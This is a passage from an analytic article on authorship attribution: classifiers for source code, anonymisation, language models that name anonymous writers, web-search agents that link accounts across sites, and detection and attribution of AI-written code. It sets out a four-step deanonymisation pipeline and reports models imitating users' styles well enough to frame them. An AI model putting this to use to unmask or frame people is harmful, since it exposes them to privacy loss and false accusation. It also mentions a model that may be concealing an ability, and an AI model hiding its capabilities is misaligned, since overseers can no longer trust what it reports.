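Gong and Zhong included unknown authors in their tests, but their system had no way to reject them. They trained a network on one year of commits to a project and tested it on commits from 3 to 48 months later. For comparison, they split a single year's commits at random into training and test sets. Accuracy was an average of 42.98% lower on the later commits than with the random split.

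The paper doesn't specify whether the 42.98% drop is in percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, but its other figures suggest points. Two methods for updating the network reached 61.50% and 42.50% accuracy, which the paper describes as improvements of 29.33% and 10.32%. Subtracting each improvement gives the same starting accuracy, about 32.2%. Treating the improvements as relative gives two different starting accuracies, 47.6% and 38.5%, for what should be the same network. If the 42.98% drop is also in points, accuracy fell from about 75% to 32%, and the 61.89% drop between projects is probably in points too.

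The 43-point drop reflects both changes in programmers' styles and newcomers joining the project. Because overall accuracy is p × a, a network that stayed 75% accurate on the people it trained on would fall to 32% if newcomers wrote 57% of the test samples. Gong and Zhong don't separate the two effects. Newcomers fully explain some results, such as the zero accuracy in one test where none of the six authors had appeared in training. But accuracy on individual long-term contributors also fell over time in four of the five projects, so newcomers can't be the whole cause.

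A network can also score well on such a test without recognising much style. In one test between projects, three of the four authors were unknown. The fourth had written 1,776 of the 2,148 lines, and the network attributed most of the files to him. Attributing every line to him would have been right for 83% of the lines, even though it would have misattributed everything the three unknown authors wrote.

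### Newer models, the same closed list

In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) tested whether language models trained on code do better. They adapted seven models to six datasets with about 12,000 samples by 463 developers. Each model chose from a fixed list of authors, and cross-validation put every author in both the training and the test data, so the study included no unknown authors.

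The language models separated authors better than an earlier network did, but how well depended on the data. Dipongkor and colleagues compared the similarities between files by the same author with those between files by different authors. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the separation was 0.992 for Java code from GitHub and 0.666 for solutions to programming exercises on LeetCode. For misclassified samples, it was only 0.016. Many of these came from exercises that leave little room for different solutions, and samples shorter than 200 tokens also showed too little of their author's style. An unknown author who solved the same exercise in the usual way would be just as hard to tell from a candidate.

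On the study's LeetCode data, accuracy was 64% for C++ and 94% for C#, although there were far more C++ samples. Dipongkor and colleagues put this down to less variety of style in C++. But 142 people had written the C++ samples and only four had written the C# ones, so a classifier could have narrowed the candidates to four just by recognizing the language.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite programs without changing what they do, and checked on LeetCode that the new versions still worked. The rewrites caused the earlier network to name the wrong author 42% of the time, and all the language models except Code Llama made this error less often. The test still used only programs by known authors, and the classifiers could not answer "unknown". With a rejection threshold, they might have given that answer for some of the rewritten programs instead of naming the wrong author.

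### Imitation and anonymisation

An open-world classifier rejects files whose style matches no candidate, so it accepts a successful imitation of a candidate's style. As with copied code, a threshold strict enough to reject the imitation would also reject many of the candidate's genuine files.

A test should treat hiding one's own style as a separate aim. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, distinguish between making a system choose the wrong person and being anonymous. In their example with four programmers, the system's confidences are 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The true author has 0.6, so the system names the wrong person, but anyone who checks the top two will find the right one. If all four confidences are 0.25, they don't distinguish the true author from the other three.

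A system with a rejection threshold would probably return "unknown" for four equal scores, so the author would escape identification but nobody would be wrongly accused, whereas the confidence of 0.7 might pass the threshold and get an innocent person blamed.

Horlboge and colleagues proved that no method can make every program anonymous against every possible attribution system. Such a method would have to turn two people's programs into identical code if they did the same thing, since any remaining difference could identify one of the two people. Programs that do different things would stay different, so comparing the resulting code would show whether any two programs do the same thing, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

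Horlboge and colleagues tested three ways to hide who wrote a piece of code, using code by 30 developers: rewriting it in a standard form, imitating another developer and obfuscating it. All three worked at first but lost much of their effect once the attribution system had trained on protected code. Even against the strongest protection, an obfuscator, the system identified the right developer up to 24% of the time, compared with 3.3% for random guessing. All 30 developers were on the candidate list, so the experiment doesn't show how often a threshold would catch an outsider who imitates one of them.

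To find that out, researchers would need to test the system on imitations by unknown authors and count separately how many it assigned to the person being imitated, how many to someone else and how many it rejected. Only the first count measures the risk of framing someone. The rewrites in the language-model study don't measure it, because they counted as successful if the system gave any wrong name. Neither do the relabelled commits in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, which represent an impersonator who uses someone's name without copying their style. Researchers would also need to count disguised writing separately, because in the tests on prose the score that worked best against imitation worked worst against disguise.

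Researchers should run the imitation test twice, before and after training the system on other imitations, because the results on protected code changed so much with training. Different people should write the imitations for training and for the final test. Otherwise the system may learn to recognise particular imitators, as the image network learned to reject particular negatives.

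## Using language models that name a person without a candidate list

The systems described so far compare a disputed text with samples that someone has collected. A general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can name an author from the disputed text alone. It is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, much of which carries a name, such as a byline, a username beside a comment or a paper's author list. Linking names to subjects, opinions and turns of phrase improves those predictions. When someone pastes in an unsigned text and asks who wrote it, the model can answer with the name that fits best.

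A trained classifier chooses from a written list of authors that the analyst knows. A language model's candidates are the authors it learned about in training. No one compiled a list of these authors or can extract one from the model, and the model learned some of them better than others. The in-set share, p, becomes the share of texts whose authors the model can recognise.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes both a correct and a failed identification by Claude Opus 4.7. Given 125 words of her unpublished column, Claude named her, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer. She then tried chat messages by a friend who publishes little. Claude failed to identify the friend and named two other people from the same chat channel, including Piper. Like a closed-set classifier, it attributed the text to people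 who resembled the true author.

### Eighteen thousand texts the models had not seen

Desai and colleagues ran the largest test of this ability. They gave each model one text and asked for a name, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the evidence for the answer. The model had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. To rule out simple recall of a signed copy, they used texts that either had no public link to their authors or had appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. (Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its training data reportedly stop in June.)

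| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
| New papers on language processing (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |
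| Public reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |

The ICML result is the most striking. The reviews came from 3,342 people, and neither the texts nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One of the researchers, who had helped run the conference, did the ICML work alone, with ethics approval. The public reviews score lowest, partly because about half of them are AI-written, according to a detector. On the remaining public reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 39.3% of the time.

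These results reflect more than writing style. In the public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. But subject matter alone rarely identifies a reviewer. Given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly 2% of the time, compared with 28% when given the review.

Desai and colleagues also had another model reword the texts while keeping their content. Opus 5.5's accuracy on the private reviews fell from 41% to about 16%, so it evidently relied heavily on wording there. On papers, its accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. A name inferred from the research field is poor evidence for choosing between two colleagues in that field.

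The model's explanation doesn't show which kind of evidence it used. Claude named Piper, who is associated with effective altruism, as the author of a film review and justified this by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film, which Piper doubts.

### A reviewer list with people missing

An investigator trying to unmask an ICML reviewer could start with the list of reviewers that the conference published. Desai and colleagues added the list's 3,672 names to the prompt for 2,000 of the reviews and told Fable 5.2 that the author had to be one of them. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%.

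It could not have gone above 84.1%, because reviewers could opt out of the public list. The figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Reviews | Right name | No right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer on the list | 1,682 | 1,522 | 160 |
| Reviewer not on the list | 318 | 0 | 318 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,522 | 478 |

When the reviewer was on the candidate list, the model was correct about 90% of the time. Two-thirds of its failures were on reviews by people missing from the list. The organisers compiled the list themselves and knew who had taken part, so it was about as good as a candidate list gets, but nearly one review in six was still written by someone who wasn't on it.

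The list also prevents correct answers when the reviewer is not on it. If Fable 5.2 had recognised the unlisted reviewers as often as everyone else, it would have named about 176 of those 318 correctly without the list. The true number may be lower, since people who opt out of a public list may also publish less. An obvious precaution is to run the model both with and without the list and check any disagreement closely.

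Names help only if the model has learned something about the people named. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) gave three smaller models a list of anonymous labels without writing samples. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three labels, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and 8.0% of the time with 15 labels, compared with 6.7% for guessing.

### Whom the model can recognise

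An analyst can check whether a model knows a particular person, although nobody can print out a full list of the people it might name. Desai and colleagues gave each model a name or username, with no text, asked it to rate the name's familiarity from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3.

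On Reddit, Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the rest with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting volume over the past year. One model's ratings can also predict which writers another model will identify. Opus 5.5 named the correct writer for 56% of stories by people whom Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated as familiar, and for under 1% of the other stories.

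Familiarity can't serve as a rejection threshold, because looking it up requires the true author's name. It can show how much evidence a model's failure to name a suspect provides. Suppose an employer has 125 suspects and the model rates 110 of them as unfamiliar. Its failure to name any of the 110 is almost no evidence about whether they wrote the text, and any name it gives will probably belong to one of the other 15 or to somebody outside the company.

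Which authors a model can name also depends on how much computing time it has to reason. With more time, Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit accounts it rated slightly familiar rose from 8% to 38%. Its accuracy on accounts it rated unfamiliar was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

Models also remember some people's words better than others'. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could name the speakers of quotations, using speakers matched for fame. The models were more accurate for White speakers, especially White men, and less likely to leave their names out.

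### What happens when the author is unfamiliar

The models in the main experiment nearly always named somebody. Fable 5.2 gave no name for only 6.9% of documents, counting refusals, blocked requests and answers of "anonymous". Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through Fable 5.2 five times. It was right every time on 92.7% of comments by the users most familiar to it, but on only one of 281 comments (0.4%) by users it rated completely unfamiliar. Without a threshold, its false accusation rate for people it doesn't recognise must therefore be close to that of a closed-set classifier.

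The instructions are partly responsible, since they asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure. Desai and colleagues also tried a simple prompt that just asked who wrote the text, and they tried each prompt both through Anthropic's programming interface (API) and through Claude Code, its coding tool. For 500 Reddit comments, with familiar users over-represented, the results were:

| Prompt and route | Comments given a name | Right names | Names that are right |
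|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, API | 480 | 181 | 38% |
| Simple, API | 296 | 157 | 53% |
| Detailed, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 50% |
| Simple, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 65% |

Through the API, the simple prompt produced 24 fewer correct names and 160 fewer wrong ones. In place of most of the missing names, the model responded that it couldn't identify the writer, so allowing that response works as a crude rejection rule.

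In runs through Claude Code, most of the missing answers were refusals, usually on the grounds that a wrong name could hurt someone. With the simple prompt, these refusals also eliminated most of the correct names. A "no name" result can therefore mean that the model refused to answer when it could have named the author correctly.

Refusals also change from one version to the next. In the LessWrong post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a writer whom Opus 4.7 had often identified reports that Opus 4.8 refused far more often and that its guesses were all wrong. Commenters disagreed about whether Opus 4.8 had lost the ability to identify the writer or was hiding it. Either way, an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

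An analyst also has to keep outside hints away from the model. One reader who repeated Piper's test kept getting the names of writers listed in their own account settings. Desai and colleagues mostly used APIs because they once saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written.

### Stated confidence as a rejection score

The confidence a model states turns out to be a good basis for rejection, at least for the Claude models. On the public texts (stories, papers, Reddit comments and public reviews), Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures:

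| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy at 25% confidence or more | Right answers kept | Wrong answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 86.6% | 80% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 76.2% | 82% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 52.6% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 52.2% | 77% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 7.4% | 99% | 70% |

One likely reason is that a language model's stated confidence doesn't have to add up to one over a list, as a random forest's vote shares do. The model can give its best guess 5% and leave the other 95% to people it hasn't named. The familiarity ratings also suggest that these models have some usable information about which people they are familiar with.

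A model's confidence is still not the probability that its answer is correct. Fable 5.2 averaged 17% confidence with 27% accuracy, while DeepSeek averaged 43% confidence with 5% accuracy. Each model therefore needs its own calibration curve and threshold.

The 87% also depends on who wrote the test texts. Of every 1,000 answers, Fable 5.2 got 270 right and 730 wrong, and about 217 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones passed the threshold. Suppose another 1,000 texts come from people who publish much less, so that only 27 answers are right. At the same rates, about 22 right names and 45 wrong ones would pass, so only about a third of the names that passed would be right.

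Agreement between runs offers a second, imperfect check, much like the repeated comparisons that Koppel and colleagues used. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer in all five runs for 404 of 1,240 Reddit comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were right. The other 94 were wrong, although the model's wrong answers tended to change from run to run.

Nobody has yet measured the false accusation rate using a threshold fixed in advance and a separate group of writers unfamiliar to the model. The published figures combine wrong names given for unfamiliar writers with wrong names given for familiar ones.

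Source code is a larger gap, since all six collections are prose. Fable 5.2 named the users behind 79% of comments in Reddit's C++ forum, compared with 13% in one about anthropology, but the C++ comments are prose about programming. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tests language models on code, but the task is to identify which AI model wrote a solution. One reason to expect lower accuracy for human programmers is that a username appears beside a comment, whereas a source file often doesn't show who wrote which line, so a model has less chance to connect the code with a name. Compiled programs would presumably be harder still.

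Anyone could also use a model to frame a prolific writer by imitating their style. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users. For 45% of the 166 users it rated familiar and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target.

### Adding a search

A model that can search the web can name people it doesn't remember from training. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built such an agent and gave it profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. All the users had linked their profiles to their real identities, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. In a second test, on interviews with 33 scientists,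 it named 11. The researchers judged nine of those identifications to be correct, though they had no certain way to check.

The same team built a pipeline for matching people across two large collections, so it does have a candidate list. To find the Hacker News account that belongs to a given profile on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, it works in four steps:

1. Extract: a language model summarises what each account's posts and each LinkedIn profile reveal about the person, such as jobs, places and interests.
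2. Search: the system turns the summaries into embeddings and retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the profile.
3. Reason: a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or answers that none fits, and a stronger model then examines the chosen pair.
4. Calibrate: the stronger model states its confidence, and the system declines to match if this is below a threshold.

The embeddings capture what people say about themselves and little of how they write. In another test, the model was instructed to leave out tone and swearing as too common to be useful.

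In that test, the system tried to match the earlier part of each Reddit user's comment history to the later part, with a gap of at least a year between them. The model had to choose one of the 15 closest candidates and could not decline. A second model then compared the proposed matches two at a time to rank them by plausibility, and the system dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This ranking needs many cases at once, so it doesn't suit an investigator with one anonymous account.

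A third test matched users of Reddit's main film forum with their posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. The table shows recall, the share of people the system matched correctly, when the threshold is strict enough for 90%, 98% or 99% of its matches to be right:

| Test | Candidates | 90% right | 98% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |
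| Earlier to later Reddit comments | 10,000 | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |
| Between film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

The reasoning step matters most at strict thresholds. In the LinkedIn test, search alone matched only 4.4% of people at 99% precision. Recall also rises with more material. Between film forums, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

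Everyone in these tests had a true match among the candidates, so p was 1. Lermen and colleagues argue that the false-positive rate from these tests should carry over to ordinary accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about them. Even if it does carry over, precision will be lower wherever p is lower.

They examined this problem by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no match. From the results, they calculated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, a version without the ranking step would still match about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision.

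The test is too small to support that last figure. For 90% of its matches to be right at such a low p, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million of the users without a match, and the test included only 5,000 of them. Presumably none of the 5,000 passed the threshold, but the true false-match rate could still be as high as 0.06%, and then only about 1.5% of the matches would be right. With 9% recall, zero false matches among 5,000 users supports 90% precision only if at least 6% of the people in question have a match.

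## Allowing for an author that is an AI model

If a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT wrote a disputed file, a closed-set classifier with only human candidates will still attribute it to one of them. This happens even when the list includes everyone who could have sent the file, because the person who sent it isn't its author.

AI can also distort the known samples. Suppose Ana has an AI assistant write much of her code, while Ben writes his own. A classifier trained on their files learns the assistant's habits as Ana's, and may attribute to her any file that the same assistant wrote for somebody else. A rejection threshold does little to prevent this error, because the file resembles her known work. If Ben starts using the assistant too, his code will also become harder to distinguish from Ana's.

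### Part person, part model

Many texts have no single author. Desai and colleagues distinguish between who came up with a text's ideas and who put them into words. Either can be a person or a model, so there are four combinations. If Ana decides what a review should say and a model writes it up, naming Ana as the author is correct for the ideas but not for the wording.

A detector classified about half of the public journal reviews in their study as AI-written. When asked for a human author, the language models gave the listed reviewer's name for only 1% to 4% of those reviews. The figure is low partly because the prompt asked for a person even when a model had written the text. Also, the "right" name was only that of the person who signed the review, who may have supplied all of the ideas or none of them.

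It makes sense to check for AI writing before trying to identify a human author. This check now works well on prose. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. When another model had rewritten or polished a person's text, Gemini 4 Carbon classified the wording as AI-written about 81% of the time, although some of those edits had changed only about 2% of the words.

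Code is harder, at least for the detectors that Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested in *AICD Bench*, which contains two million code samples by people and 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in three programming languages, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of program. Every trained detector did worse overall than random guessing. When only the kind of program changed, the average F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.20. All the detectors flagged some of the same human programs as AI-written, but no AI-written program got past all of them.

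Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training for the task, did better than any of the trained detectors, with an F1 of 0.62 on a smaller sample. It dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. On prose, GPT-4o correctly judged both the ideas and the wording for 27% of texts, while Fable 5.2 did so for 91%.

Another test in *AICD Bench* included human code that a model had rewritten or completed. The best detector recognised 39% of it as mixed and labelled 58% as entirely AI-written. A student who asked a model to tidy up her own program could therefore be accused of not writing it at all.

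### Choosing from a fixed list of models

Once an analyst knows that a model wrote some code, the next question is which one. Most studies answer it with another closed list.

Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, gave 4,000 small programming tasks to eight models and collected 32,000 programs in C. Their main classifier chose among five of the eight: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate test, it distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

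Comments help a good deal in identifying the author, but anyone can delete them. Without comments, a simpler classifier's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. The tasks also came from only 300 templates, such as sorting an array of a given size, so each template was used about 13 times. Unless the researchers put all of a template's tasks in either the training set or the test set, the classifier trained on near copies of its test tasks.

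Bisztray and colleagues did try some entirely new prompts, and the classifier attributed the resulting code correctly with 99% to 100% confidence. But that code came from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both among the classifier's known authors. Bisztray and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment is closed-set and leave unseen models to future work. They could already have run a small test by using the three models missing from the five-way comparison as unknown authors. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) extends this kind of attribution to four programming languages, again with a fixed set of models, in this case four.

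Because new model versions appear so often, Orel and colleagues attribute code to a family of models, such as Llama or Gemini, instead of a single version. Their system assigns each sample to one of 11 families or to "human". The best classifier had an F1 of 0.33, averaged over the 12 classes, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. It recognised 99.6% of human code and 80.7% of OpenAI's, but only 7% of DeepSeek's. It labelled nearly half of StarCoder's code as human. The StarCoder family was trained mostly on public human code.

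The benchmark also includes models that were missing from training, each from one of the 11 families. Averaged over all the classifiers, F1 was 0.149 for models seen in training and 0.046 for unseen ones. Training on some of a family's models evidently did little to help the classifiers recognise the others. For text from a model outside the 11 families, the classifiers would have no correct label to choose.

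### New models under familiar names

A general language model can name an AI author without any list, just as it can name a person. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies, or labs, write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, 2,542 texts in all. They then asked five models who had written each one. The table shows how often the answer was right:

| Model giving the answer | Lab, texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, texts by eight other labs | Exact model, all texts |
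|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Overall, Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 59.9% of the texts. This accuracy depends on the share of texts from the three large labs, which was 38%. If that share had been 90%, the model would have been right about 93% of the time.

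The exact model is much harder to name. Fable 5.2 correctly identified it for 64% of texts by the three oldest models, released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. When it was wrong, it usually named an older model from the same lab. A version number in such an answer is therefore very weak evidence of the exact model, even when the lab is right.

The wrong guesses about the lab also follow a pattern. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 (Moonshot) and GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT.

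These mistakes make the 99.8% less reassuring. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed about 297 of the 299 Claude texts to Anthropic, but it also attributed at least 133 of the 150 texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Anthropic. Even if it made no other mistake of this kind, its answer "Anthropic" was right at most 69% of the time (297 out of 430).

### Guesswork or inherited style

These errors have two likely explanations. The model giving the answer may give a familiar name because it doesn't recognise the author. Or the new model may really write like Claude or GPT because its developer trained it on their output, a practice called distillation.

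Desai and colleagues examined the observations that each model had to list with its answer. When a text by an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was credited to Claude, the list usually contained few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing, which suggests that Claude was a fallback answer. GPT-6.1 Sol is an extreme case, since it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text.

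Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 look different. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon all noted that their texts have the same dry wit as Claude's. Opus 5.5 also noted Claude's habit of ending on a quotation, and Argon noted Claude's spaced dashes.

A model that had already settled on Claude might look for traits to justify the answer. But Opus 5.5 also attributed 88% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, and found far fewer of Claude's traits in them. Fable 5.2 was at least familiar with Moonshot, since it had recognised the lab as the source of 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases just before K3. A separate stylometric analysis, which didn't use the models' explanations, found the same shifts in style.

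Reports from outside the study also suggest that distillation occurred. Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot and Zhipu, of distilling Claude. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI, which makes Grok, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. According to a US government advisory, MiniMax and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, distilled GPT-5.

A shared style doesn't prove distillation in a particular case, because a new model could pick up some of Claude's habits from ordinary web pages. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of good-quality web text from August 2026 was AI-generated.

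A rejection threshold can catch fallback answers if the model's stated confidence is lower when it is guessing. It helps much less with an inherited style, because the resemblance is real and the answer can be confident and still wrong about the lab.

### Testing a single suspect model

Sometimes the only question is whether a particular model produced the material. This is authorship verification with a model as the candidate author. It requires some way to represent all other possible sources, but not a list of them.

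Thieu, Zhang and Bai do this for images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026). They first train a classifier on labelled images from DALL·E 3 and a few other sources. Then they train it further to label a large number of unlabelled web images "not DALL·E 3". Some of these labels will be wrong, since the web also contains DALL·E 3 images. To stop the classifier from rejecting everything, they aim to keep its average loss on the labelled images below twice the original value. The extra training made it better at telling DALL·E 3 from generators it had no labelled examples of, such as Midjourney and Firefly. An analyst could try the same with unlabelled code from public repositories, which would represent "everybody else" far better than the eight files in the test of Mallory's code.

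Anubis, a tool by Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), described in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, needs no examples from other authors. It takes a set of code samples and decides between two hypotheses, for example that at least 90% of the samples came from the suspect model or that at most 10% did. The analyst chooses the two percentages, and the test promises nothing about sets that fall between them. It works as follows:

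1. Have the suspect model write as many new samples as there are disputed ones.
2. Calculate how probable each sample in both sets is under the suspect model, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.
3. Sort the samples into buckets by probability, with each bucket covering a factor of two.
4. Compare how the two sets are spread over the buckets, and reject the suspect if they differ too much.
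5. Within each bucket, compare how often each exact program occurs in the two sets, and again reject the suspect if they differ too much.

Suppose there are three buckets, from most to least probable. The new samples split 50%, 30% and 20% across them, and the disputed samples split 20%, 30% and 50%. The running totals are 50%, 80% and 100% for the new samples and 20%, 50% and 100% for the disputed ones. The largest gap is 30 points, so with a limit of 15 points the suspect fails step 4.

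Step 5 is necessary because two models can spread their samples over the buckets in the same way and still favour different programs. A program that occurs z₁ times in the disputed set and z₂ times in the new one adds

[(z₁ − z₂)² − z₁ − z₂] / (z₁ + z₂)

to the bucket's score. If both sets come from the same model, this averages zero, because the subtracted terms cancel out the differences expected by chance. A program that occurs 30 times in one set and 10 times in the other adds 9.

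Anubis doesn't need a candidate list because it compares the disputed samples with the suspect's own output and treats any other source as a mismatch. A similar test on Ana would be impossible because she can't write 2,000 new programs on request, and nobody can calculate the probability that she would write a given program.

Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis on 164 Python problems, with about 2,000 samples for each. The AUROC was above 0.9 when the two percentages were at least 70 points apart. The suspects were small versions of DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, and all the outsiders' code came from a third small model, Stable-Code. A later version of the suspect, or a model distilled from it, would be harder to rule out.

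The test also needs the suspect model's token probabilities. An analyst can get these by running the model if it is open, but not every commercial service provides them. A bigger obstacle is that each test used 2,000 samples, all of them answers to the same problem. Someone auditing a large dataset to see which model generated it might have that many, but an investigator with one anonymous file does not.
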